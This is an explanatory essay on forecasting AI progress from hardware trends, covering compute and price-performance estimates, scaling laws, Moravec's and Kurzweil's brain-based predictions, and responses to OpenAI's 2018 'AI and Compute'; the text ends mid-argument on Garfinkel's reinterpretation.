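# Hardware trends as a basis for forecasting AI progress, and how to plan when their meaning is disputed

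## What hardware trends measure, and what a forecast has to add

Hardware-based forecasting of artificial intelligence (AI) means extending trends in the price, supply and use of computer chips to estimate when AI systems will gain future abilities. Forecasters have worked this way since the 1980s because chips and their prices are easier to measure than ideas. But people who accept the same measurements have reached dates decades apart, so it matters how much the measurements can settle and what a government or company should do while the rest is disputed.

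### Compute and how people count it

"Compute" means computing resources, and the word can refer to either an amount of work (the number of basic operations a computer has performed) or a capacity (the number it can perform each second). The usual unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a movable decimal point. Capacity is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 introduction to the subject, compares the number of operations to the distance of a trip, which takes more or less time depending on the vehicle.

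An AI model uses compute in training and in inference. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit a body of data. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. By convention, it counts only the final run, not developers' earlier trial runs. Inference compute is the number of operations needed to use the trained model, including any long reasoning before it answers.

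Most developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. A common rule for language models is to count six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and chips, lists 3.1 × 10^23. The largest run in Epoch's summary of its findings, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

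Price-performance is how much computing capacity a dollar buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it in FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar of purchase price, using 32-bit numbers throughout so that old and new chips can be compared. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further. Some of the past growth in operations per second therefore came from less precise arithmetic, which can add little more.

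Chip supply is the total computing capacity of the AI chips that manufacturers produce or sell in a period. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates it for each chip designer, using methods that depend on what the company discloses. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. This is a sales figure, so it may include chips that don't yet have a building and a power connection.

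Better methods also let developers reach a given result with fewer operations. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI trained newer models only until they matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image-recognition model, on a standard test. They found a 44-fold saving in compute, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*. This fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. For example, a run that uses ten times the operations of a base-year model, with methods that need a fifth as many operations for the same result, has 50 times the effective compute.

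### From chips sold to effects in the world

A forecast that begins with chips and ends with a claim about society links five quantities: chips sold, compute used on one model, effective compute, measured ability, and effects in the world. People count or estimate each quantity, but getting from one to the next requires assumptions.

| Step | What people count or estimate | What the forecaster assumes |
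|---|---|---|
| Chips sold to compute used on one model | Chip sales; operations in past training runs | The share of chips one developer gives to one run, how long it lasts, how close to peak speed the chips work |
| Compute on one model to effective compute | Savings in compute at a fixed test score | That savings on one test carry over to other abilities, and continue |
| Effective compute to measured ability | Prediction error; test scores | That past relations hold at scales nobody has tried |
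| Measured ability to effects in the world | Adoption, revenue and employment, after the fact | That test scores carry over to real work, and how fast organisations change |

Even estimating a single model's training compute from chip sales takes judgement. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models (the most advanced of their time) has grown 5x a year since 2020, while the capacity of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. Training runs can outgrow chip supply only by lasting longer or by using a larger share of the chips. Epoch finds that runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year. Dividing 5 by 2.5 and then by 1.4 leaves another 1.4x a year for growth in the share. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different periods, but the share cannot exceed 100%. Anyone who extends the 5x trend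 for a decade is therefore making an assumption about how companies will divide up their chips, whether or not they state it.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are even less precise. Epoch estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the level. That price also reflects cheaper chips and sellers' margins, so it doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone. Still, a hundredfold spread between performance levels is a reason to distrust any single rate of algorithmic progress applied to all of them.

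### How much of the growth is money

The 5x figure has a 90% interval of 4x to 6x in Epoch's summary. For the cost of training, Epoch gives growth of 3.5x a year. Since the compute in a run equals its cost multiplied by the operations each dollar buys, dividing the two growth rates leaves the contribution of cheaper computing:

5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.4

Cheaper computing multiplies training compute by about 1.4 each year, and extra spending multiplies it by another 3.5. Over five years at these rates, training compute rises about 3,100-fold, with a factor of 525 from extra spending and a factor of 6 from cheaper computing.

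Spending depends on how much investors and companies are willing to risk, and it can stop. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2023 dollars. If costs kept growing 3.5x a year, a comparable run would cost about $21 billion after three years and more than $260 billion after five. If budgets stopped growing, it would take about four and a half years for cheaper computing alone to produce the increase in training compute that has been happening each year.

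The 1.4 is derived from two other estimates, so it should be checked against a direct measurement. Epoch has measured chip price-performance by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year, or 1.49x, between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

The two numbers are close, though they measure different things over different periods. The direct measurement covers three years, while the compute trend goes back to 2020. Epoch gives no starting year for the 3.5x. The direct measurement also counts only the purchase price of the chip, but chips are only about half the cost of training, and other hardware and energy make up the rest. For speed, it uses the peak on the chip's specification sheet, and real workloads run slower than that.

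The improvement was also uneven. Price-performance rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over sales. A forecaster would have found near-stagnation in the data up to summer 2024, but rapid growth in the following eighteen months alone. Epoch estimates that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown about 1.3x a year.

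The spending figure is less certain. A separate Epoch page, whose table of models begins in 2016, puts the growth in training costs at 2.4x a year, while the November dashboard puts it at 3.5x. Dividing compute growth by 2.4 suggests that operations per dollar grow 2.1x a year, well above the multi-year trends in chip prices. The most likely reason is that the compute and cost trends cover different periods. The same table allows a cleaner comparison of GPT-3, which cost $2 million, and Grok 4, which cost $500 million, because it lists both compute and cost for each model. Operations per dollar rose about 6.5-fold between them in just over five years, or 1.4x a year. Rounding in the costs alone could put that rate anywhere from 1.3x to 1.5x.

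An estimate based on chip counts rather than spending gives a similar result. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an Epoch estimate that using more chips accounts for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for 33% and better chips for 27%. More chips and longer runs both cost money, so roughly a quarter of the growth comes from the hardware itself.

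The length of training runs is also limited, because past a certain point a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. Epoch AI puts this economic limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027. Its *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a limit of a full year and gives a date of 2029. In both analyses, run length grows 1.4x a year. At that rate, going from nine months to twelve takes about ten months, so the choice of limit explains less than half of the two-year difference. Both dates are uncertain, with 90% intervals of 2025 to 2029 for the nine-month limit and 2026 to 2036 for the one-year limit.

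### Scaling laws, and where they stop

Forecasters needed a reason to expect more compute to keep producing better models, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gave them one in 2020. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes and plotted their prediction error. A language model is trained to predict the next token of a text, and its error is high when it gave a low probability to the token that came next. The error fell along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grew across many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law.

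Kaplan and colleagues found that error is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and a thousand times the compute cuts it by 29%. Halving the error takes about a million times the compute (2^20).

Kaplan's team advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on the same compute budget. This improvement without extra compute is a small example of algorithmic progress. It also showed that a scaling law describes one way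 of training models and may need refitting when developers find a better one. Hoffmann's formula also includes a level of error that no amount of scale removes, because what people write next is partly unpredictable.

Neither formula contains a list of tasks. Prediction error is an average over a huge amount of text, most of it ordinary wording, and an 11% fall could come from better grammar, more facts or better arithmetic. Success at a task can also rise sharply after a small drop in error. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and fails if any one goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job about once in 200 attempts; at 99% per step it finishes about six times in ten. This modest gain in reliability would look like the sudden arrival of a new ability, and the scaling law would not have predicted when it would happen, because the law does not convert prediction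 error into reliability per step. A forecast has to get that conversion from another source, and it is the largest assumption in most hardware forecasts.

### Measuring ability directly

Researchers have tried to narrow this gap by measuring how models' abilities change over time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes.

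The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. Epoch estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, and sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to other models and to the benchmarks.

ECI is calculated from benchmark results alone and assumes nothing about a model's compute or release date, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. This matters for hardware forecasts because it makes any link between ECI and compute an empirical finding rather than a product of how the index is built. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the research paper behind the index, uses the scores to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress.

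The same gain in points can still correspond to quite different gains on individual benchmarks. Epoch estimates that when a model rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which tests machine-learning work on unusual datasets.

High scores also do not guarantee useful work. In November 2026 Kelly Hong of Epoch AI reported a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on the ECI. One institute's tasks are a narrow sample, but the result is directly relevant to whether measured ability leads to practical effects.

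Forecasters disagree widely about that step. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under the researchers' direction, treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Phrasing may explain some of the 69-year gap between those dates, since wording alone can move answers by ten to fifteen years, according to the report. Even a forecaster who predicts hardware trends correctly can still be wrong by decades about the economy.

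A forecast based on hardware data therefore needs checking in three steps. The first is to establish what the forecaster measured and over which years. The second is to identify what the forecaster assumed to get from that measurement to a date. The third is to find out what happened, both to the hardware and to the abilities it was supposed to bring.

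## Moravec and Kurzweil: dating human-level AI from the falling cost of computing

The best-known early forecasts from hardware data came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer. Each estimated how many calculations the human brain performs per second, then extrapolated the fall in computing prices to find the year when a cheap machine would perform as many. Both knew that a fast machine also needs software, and each had a reason to expect the software to follow.

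### Moravec's estimate of the brain

In the early 1970s, Moravec's programs for stereoscopic vision ran far too slowly on his laboratory's mainframe. As Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec roughly estimated that the brain performs 10^12 switching operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could do.

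For his book *Mind Children* (1988) he based a new estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood it well, and robot-vision programs already did comparable work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the calculation in full. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he assumed that each one signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, and the retina processes about ten images per second:

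100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

In the unit of the time, this is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina by volume:

10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS

The second multiplication is the weaker one. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The 1998 paper gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Using that ratio with the same retina figure would give 10^12, a hundredth of the estimate based on volume.

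Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so matching Deep Blue would have taken about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if the brain's true figure were 10^16 instructions per second, it would be a three-thousandth, which is no less plausible.

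### From the brain to a date

Moravec chose $1,000 as the price at which a machine "brain" would make economic sense. He plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900 and found that it had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. In a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he estimated that the personal computers of 1999 were a million times less powerful than the brain. A millionfold gain takes 20 doublings (2^20 ≈ 1,050,000), so the gap would close in 2019 with a doubling every year, or in 2029 with a doubling every 18 months. In his 1998 paper, he predicted that home computers would match the brain's computing power before 2030.

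*Mind Children* had also pointed to 2020 or 2030, but for an easier goal of 10^13 operations per second in a $10,000 machine. Ten years later, Moravec raised the goal to ten times the speed at a tenth of the price. His forecast date barely changed because new data from the 1990s showed costs falling faster.

Moravec predicted that the hardware for human-level AI would arrive by 2030, a date people often cite as his prediction for human-level AI itself. He compared computers' growing abilities to a flood that had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the highest peaks, such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century, by about 2048.

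### Kurzweil's steeper curve

Kurzweil used a similar cost history but expected the growth rate to keep rising. In his Scientific American article *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he wrote that computer speed per unit of cost had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 and every two years from 1950 to 1966, and was by then doubling every year. He called this the law of accelerating returns, in which each advance speeds up the next.

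Kurzweil also used a higher estimate of the brain's computing power than Moravec did. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he estimated that the brain has a hundred trillion connections between neurons, all working at once, and performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, or 200 per connection. He later rounded the total to 10^16. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. For the price to fall 100,000-fold in those 14 years, performance per dollar would have to double about every ten months.

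Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029. He has said that by then a computer will pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that in 2029 AI will "do everything that any human being can do." By 2045 he expects people to have merged with machines and multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold, an event he calls the Singularity. He expected human-level AI to arrive about six years after the necessary hardware became affordable. He told Edge that his software forecast was more controversial than his hardware forecast, and he expected the software to come largely from studying how the brain works.

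### What happened to the price of computing

In *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared four long-run price histories. It found that computing per dollar had improved tenfold about every four years over the preceding quarter century. Since the 1940s, instructions per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years, and floating-point operations per dollar had grown tenfold every 7.7 years. Two of the four histories draw on Moravec's data, so their agreement with him is only partly independent. One of these, by the economist William Nordhaus, shows growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year from 1980, so the acceleration that Kurzweil projected forward had followed two slow decades.

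The trend then slowed. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* used launch prices and peak 32-bit speeds for graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many simple operations in parallel and were by then the cheapest source of computing. Between about 2011 and 2017, their performance per dollar improved at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years. A second dataset, of measured benchmark speeds, gave 12 years. AI Impacts warned that its data were messy and that it was more likely to have caught errors that produced unbelievable results than errors that produced plausible ones.

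Moravec's millionfold gap is six factors of ten. Starting in 1999, the two rates give very different dates:

- Tenfold every 4 years: 6 × 4 = 24 years, or 2023
- Tenfold every 10 to 16 years: 60 to 96 years, or 2059 to 2095

The second calculation gives too late a date, because the slow rate applies only from about 2011. Twelve years at the old rate would have narrowed the gap by a factor of a thousand. Closing the remaining thousandfold gap at the slow rate would take another 30 to 48 years, which gives 2041 to 2059. By this estimate, the slowdown delayed Moravec's date by 18 to 36 years.

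The hardware arrived much sooner. By 2020, Nvidia's V100, a data-centre GPU, performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000 (Carlsmith 2020, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*). At that price, it had ten times the speed specified in *Mind Children*. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that launched at $1,599 in 2022, reaches about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Adjusted for inflation, that is close to Moravec's target of 10^14 for $1,000, though the price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

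The extrapolation failed because the kind of machine changed. Moravec's curve followed general-purpose computers, and the moves to GPUs and to less precise arithmetic each brought a large one-time saving that neither rate includes. An Epoch AI study of 47 AI chips found that lower-precision formats and specialised circuits run about ten times as fast as standard 32-bit arithmetic, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. AI Impacts counted only 32-bit speed. These are also peak speeds, and a program that jumps between scattered pieces of data would not reach them.

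Computing prices have also fallen faster than they did in the AI Impacts data. By Epoch AI's estimates, they have fallen at a rate of tenfold every 8.3 years since the early 2010s, and tenfold every 5.8 years from 2023 to 2025. If prices fell from the V100's 2020 level at the slower rate, 10^14 FLOP/s would cost $1,000 in 2028. At the faster rate, it would cost that in 2026. Moravec's date for the hardware therefore holds even if gaming cards are excluded.

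Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2020, according to a timeline in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything*. At the V100's price, $1,000 bought about 10^13 that year, a thousandth as much. At Epoch's two rates of improvement, it would buy the predicted amount in about 2045 or 2037.

### How much the brain estimate matters

Moravec's success on price is meaningful only to the extent that his figure of 10^14 for the brain is right. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy, objected that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion, such as anticipating movement and adapting to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina, although they may use far more than the job requires. Scaling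 from the retina to the brain adds further doubt, because the factor ranges from 1,000 to a million depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use.

Carlsmith gave more weight to a count of signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (the junctions between neurons), and each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, and he put the chance that matching them takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

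Other estimates span a much wider range. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used a set collected by AI Impacts that runs from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. He credited the lowest figure to Moravec, whose published figures were 10^13 and 10^14. The table below shows when $1,000 would buy each amount, starting from 10^13 FLOP/s in 2020. Using gaming-card prices would make the dates a few years earlier.

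| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Tenfold every 4 years | Tenfold every 8.3 years | Tenfold every 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 (lowest in the collection) | 2022 | 2024 | 2028 |
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 2024 | 2028 | 2036 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 2028 | 2037 | 2052 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 2032 | 2045 | 2068 |
| 10^18 (median of the collection) | 2040 | 2062 | 2100 |
| 10^25 (highest in the collection) | 2068 | 2120 | 2212 |

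Even at the fastest rate, the choice of brain estimate moves the date by 46 years. Part of this spread arises because the estimates are for different tasks. The 10^25 figure is for simulating the brain's chemistry, while Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10^18, also listed in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, is for simulating each neuron's firing. Moravec wanted a machine that did the same job as the brain by any efficient method, which should take less computing power, so the highest figures are a poor objection to his forecast. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 is a fairer comparison, but at Epoch's long-run rate it still moves the date by 33 years.

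### Did software follow?

Moravec argued that decades of faster computers had produced so little AI because AI researchers had not been using them. According to Moravec, general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Budgets shrank and more groups shared the money, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled yearly and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Over the same years, programs became able to read unusual typefaces, recognise continuous speech and steer vehicles over long distances.

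The strongest support for this account came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model mentioned earlier, on two gaming GPUs. Neural networks and the main method for training them were decades old, and cheap parallel hardware made a much larger network practical. Moravec had also expected learning to replace hand-written rules as computers grew faster. But AlexNet also needed more than a million labelled photographs, and better algorithms later reached the same accuracy with far less computation. AlexNet is good evidence that slow hardware had been holding AI back, but it doesn't show that fast hardware was the only thing missing.

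Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made that objection in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They argued that people can forecast progress fairly well when it comes from steady work, but not when it needs new insights. A forecast that predicts AI from cheaper chips treats the whole problem as steady work. They argued that this is valid only if the forecaster shows that no new insight is needed, and that forecasters often skip this step. Moravec did offer evidence by pointing to vision and speech programs that had improved with computer power, but those programs were still far below human ability.

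Armstrong and Sotala also reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. About a third placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Their most quoted finding, that experts predicted no differently from non-experts, was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. They thought it recorded who was an expert, but it recorded how people reached their predictions. Moravec and Kurzweil were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

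Armstrong's recount still found 36% of predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among researchers working specifically on AGI and 27% among other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, also shows that people who volunteer a date in public tend to name one about a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys. This is a reason to distrust confident dates, including Kurzweil's 2029, which was 24 years away when he gave it in 2005. It is weaker evidence against his reasoning, and he has kept to 2029 as it has come closer. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), concluded that models generally do better than expert judgement. That counts in Moravec's favour, because he used a model in which anyone can replace a number and recalculate.

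### What came true, and for what reasons

As of late 2026, Moravec's hardware forecast has held up, but mainly because GPUs and less precise arithmetic made up for a slower trend. Kurzweil's price curve was too steep. It is too early to judge his 2029 date for human-level AI or Moravec's half century for the flood. The route to software that Kurzweil described did not work out. His timeline had computers simulating an entire human brain by 2025, and nobody has done so. Today's leading models instead learned from large amounts of data, which is much closer to what Moravec described.

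Moravec's account of training was particularly good. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in each robot, to learn from huge datasets and copy the results into cheap machines. But he underestimated the scale. A factory computer of that size would perform 10^17 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^24 in a year. Training GPT-3 took a tenth of that yearly total, but training Grok 4 took about 160 times the total. Because Moravec dated AI by the cost of running a brain-sized program, he left out most of the cost of creating one. Later forecasters instead used estimates of the brain's computing power to work out training requirements.

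Moravec also misjudged what people would pay. He calculated that the best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the brain's computing power and that their successors would pass it within a decade. He thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what any human could do, so AI would have to wait for cheap computers. But AI can be copied, as he himself had described, so a developer can spread the cost of one training run over every copy of the model. Even after adjusting for inflation, xAI spent more than ten times the price of such a supercomputer on training Grok 4.

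## OpenAI's "AI and Compute" of 2018: one trend, opposite conclusions

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and compute*, which estimated the compute used to train AI systems, a quantity missing from Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, whereas chip performance had historically doubled about every two years. Some readers concluded that powerful AI was closer than they had thought, and others that progress would soon slow down.

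### What Amodei and Hernandez measured

The chart covers 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail to estimate it. It starts with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model. The largest training run is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

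Amodei and Hernandez had two ways of counting. When a paper described the model fully, they worked out the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. When it didn't, they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed share of peak speed, usually 33% for GPUs. For AlexNet, which trained for five to six days, the second method gives:

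2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

Counting AlexNet's operations directly gave almost the same answer (0.0054 petaflop/s-days against 0.0058). AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. That is about 18 doublings in the 61 months between the two systems. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

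OpenAI aimed to get each estimate right to within a factor of two or three. Even if both ends of the series were wrong by a factor of three in opposite directions, the doubling time would still be between 2.9 and 4.1 months. The result also doesn't depend on AlphaGo Zero alone. Ending the series instead with Google's 2016 translation system, which used roughly 79 petaflop/s-days, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

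Better chips explain only a small part of this growth. From 2012 to 2014, most systems trained on one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100 GPUs, and after that new training methods and specialised chips let developers spread a run over many more. Amodei and Hernandez attributed the trend mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. In 2019, OpenAI added older systems going back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. The estimates for those older systems are meant to be right only to the order of magnitude.

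The chart also leaves out important work that needed little compute. In an appendix, OpenAI listed the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. Training the paper's model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about one twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero took.

### The argument for preparing

Amodei and Hernandez saw several reasons the trend might last. Start-ups were designing chips for AI, and companies could train models on the large fleets of chips they already owned for running finished ones. The biggest training runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. They expected cost and physics to end the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon.

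"AI and Compute" was cautious about extrapolating from its chart, saying that nobody could tell from past growth alone how much longer the growth would last or what it would lead to in the meantime. But it argued that "even the reasonable potential for rapid increases in capabilities" made it critical to start addressing safety and malicious use at once.

This argument assumes that there is a reasonable chance of rapid gains and that early preparation works better than a late reaction. It doesn't assume that the trend will continue. Amodei and Hernandez did not say how large a chance counts as reasonable, how much preparation it would justify or who should pay for it.

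A month later, OpenAI used the trend to support a stronger claim. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, its co-founder Greg Brockman told two subcommittees of Congress that the trend was a reason AGI might arrive sooner than commonly expected. He defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. He expected the trend to continue, with substantial increases in compute each year for at least five years. He did not know whether that would be enough for AGI, and thought it unwise to be too confident either way.

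Brockman asked for measurement and for the foundations of international coordination, both modest requests given the stakes he described. In the hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives, he compared AGI in 2018 to the internet in the late 1950s, whose builders left out security, causing problems for users for decades. Another witness, Timothy Persons of the Government Accountability Office, agreed that the risks were real but warned against assuming the technology could do far more than it could. Both were able to recommend studying AGI without settling when it would come.

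### Carey: an unaffordable trend that might pass the brain first

Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how long anyone could pay for this growth. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including trial runs. He suggested that a large technology company might spend up to $20 billion on a single experiment, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. The US government might spend up to $200 billion on one, or 1% of national output, about the share it once spent on the Manhattan Project.

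The rest is a calculation in orders of magnitude:

- With a 3.5-month doubling time (OpenAI's original figure), compute grows by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year.
- The price of computing falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, or by 0.08 to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year.
- The cost of the largest run therefore grows by 0.78 to 0.95 orders of magnitude a year, or tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years.
- Going from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 orders of magnitude, and going to $200 billion takes 4.3.

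Carey's own results are slightly longer because in the footnotes he mistook years per tenfold increase for tenfold increases per year. Correcting the error shortens his ranges by three to six months.

| Who pays | Limit for one run | Carey's result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology company | $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| US government | $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |

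If new hardware made computing a thousand times cheaper on top of the usual improvement, the trend could last another three to four years. This gave Carey an overall range of 3.5 to 10 years. He called these figures upper bounds because developers might lose interest well before they ran out of money.

He also estimated when the trend would reach the compute needed to run a human brain for the 18 years of childhood. Using the median estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s for simulating a brain, this would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or about 3,500 times AlphaGo Zero's compute. At the 2018 growth rate, developers would reach that level within three and a half years, just as company budgets ran out. By the lowest brain estimate, AlphaGo Zero had already passed it.

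Machines may learn more slowly than people, so Carey added a harder milestone. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which would take a person almost 300 years of playing one-hour games without a break. It would take another 14 months for the trend to reach the compute needed to run a brain for that long. Simulating the evolution of nervous systems would take at least 3 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days, far beyond any affordable run.

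Reaching one of these milestones would produce human-level ability only if the program learned as efficiently as a brain, from similar data and with similar built-in knowledge. Carey thought AGI would be easier than simulating evolution, but couldn't say whether it would come before or after the 300-year milestone. As a simpler check, he suggested asking whether AGI was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet. Anyone who thought the remaining gap was larger should expect AGI to be more than six years away.

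### Garfinkel: each unit of compute bought less

Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same chart. People had already seen how much AI improved between 2012 and 2018. If compute had grown much faster than they realised, each increase in compute must have produced less progress than they thought. And if the growth came from spending that could not keep rising, progress would soon slow, with AI still less advanced than people had hoped.

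Putting numbers on this shows how much the argument depends on growth stopping. A two-year doubling is 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, and a 3.4-month doubling is 1.06. Suppose AI gained one point a year on some scale of ability, and that all of the gain came from compute:

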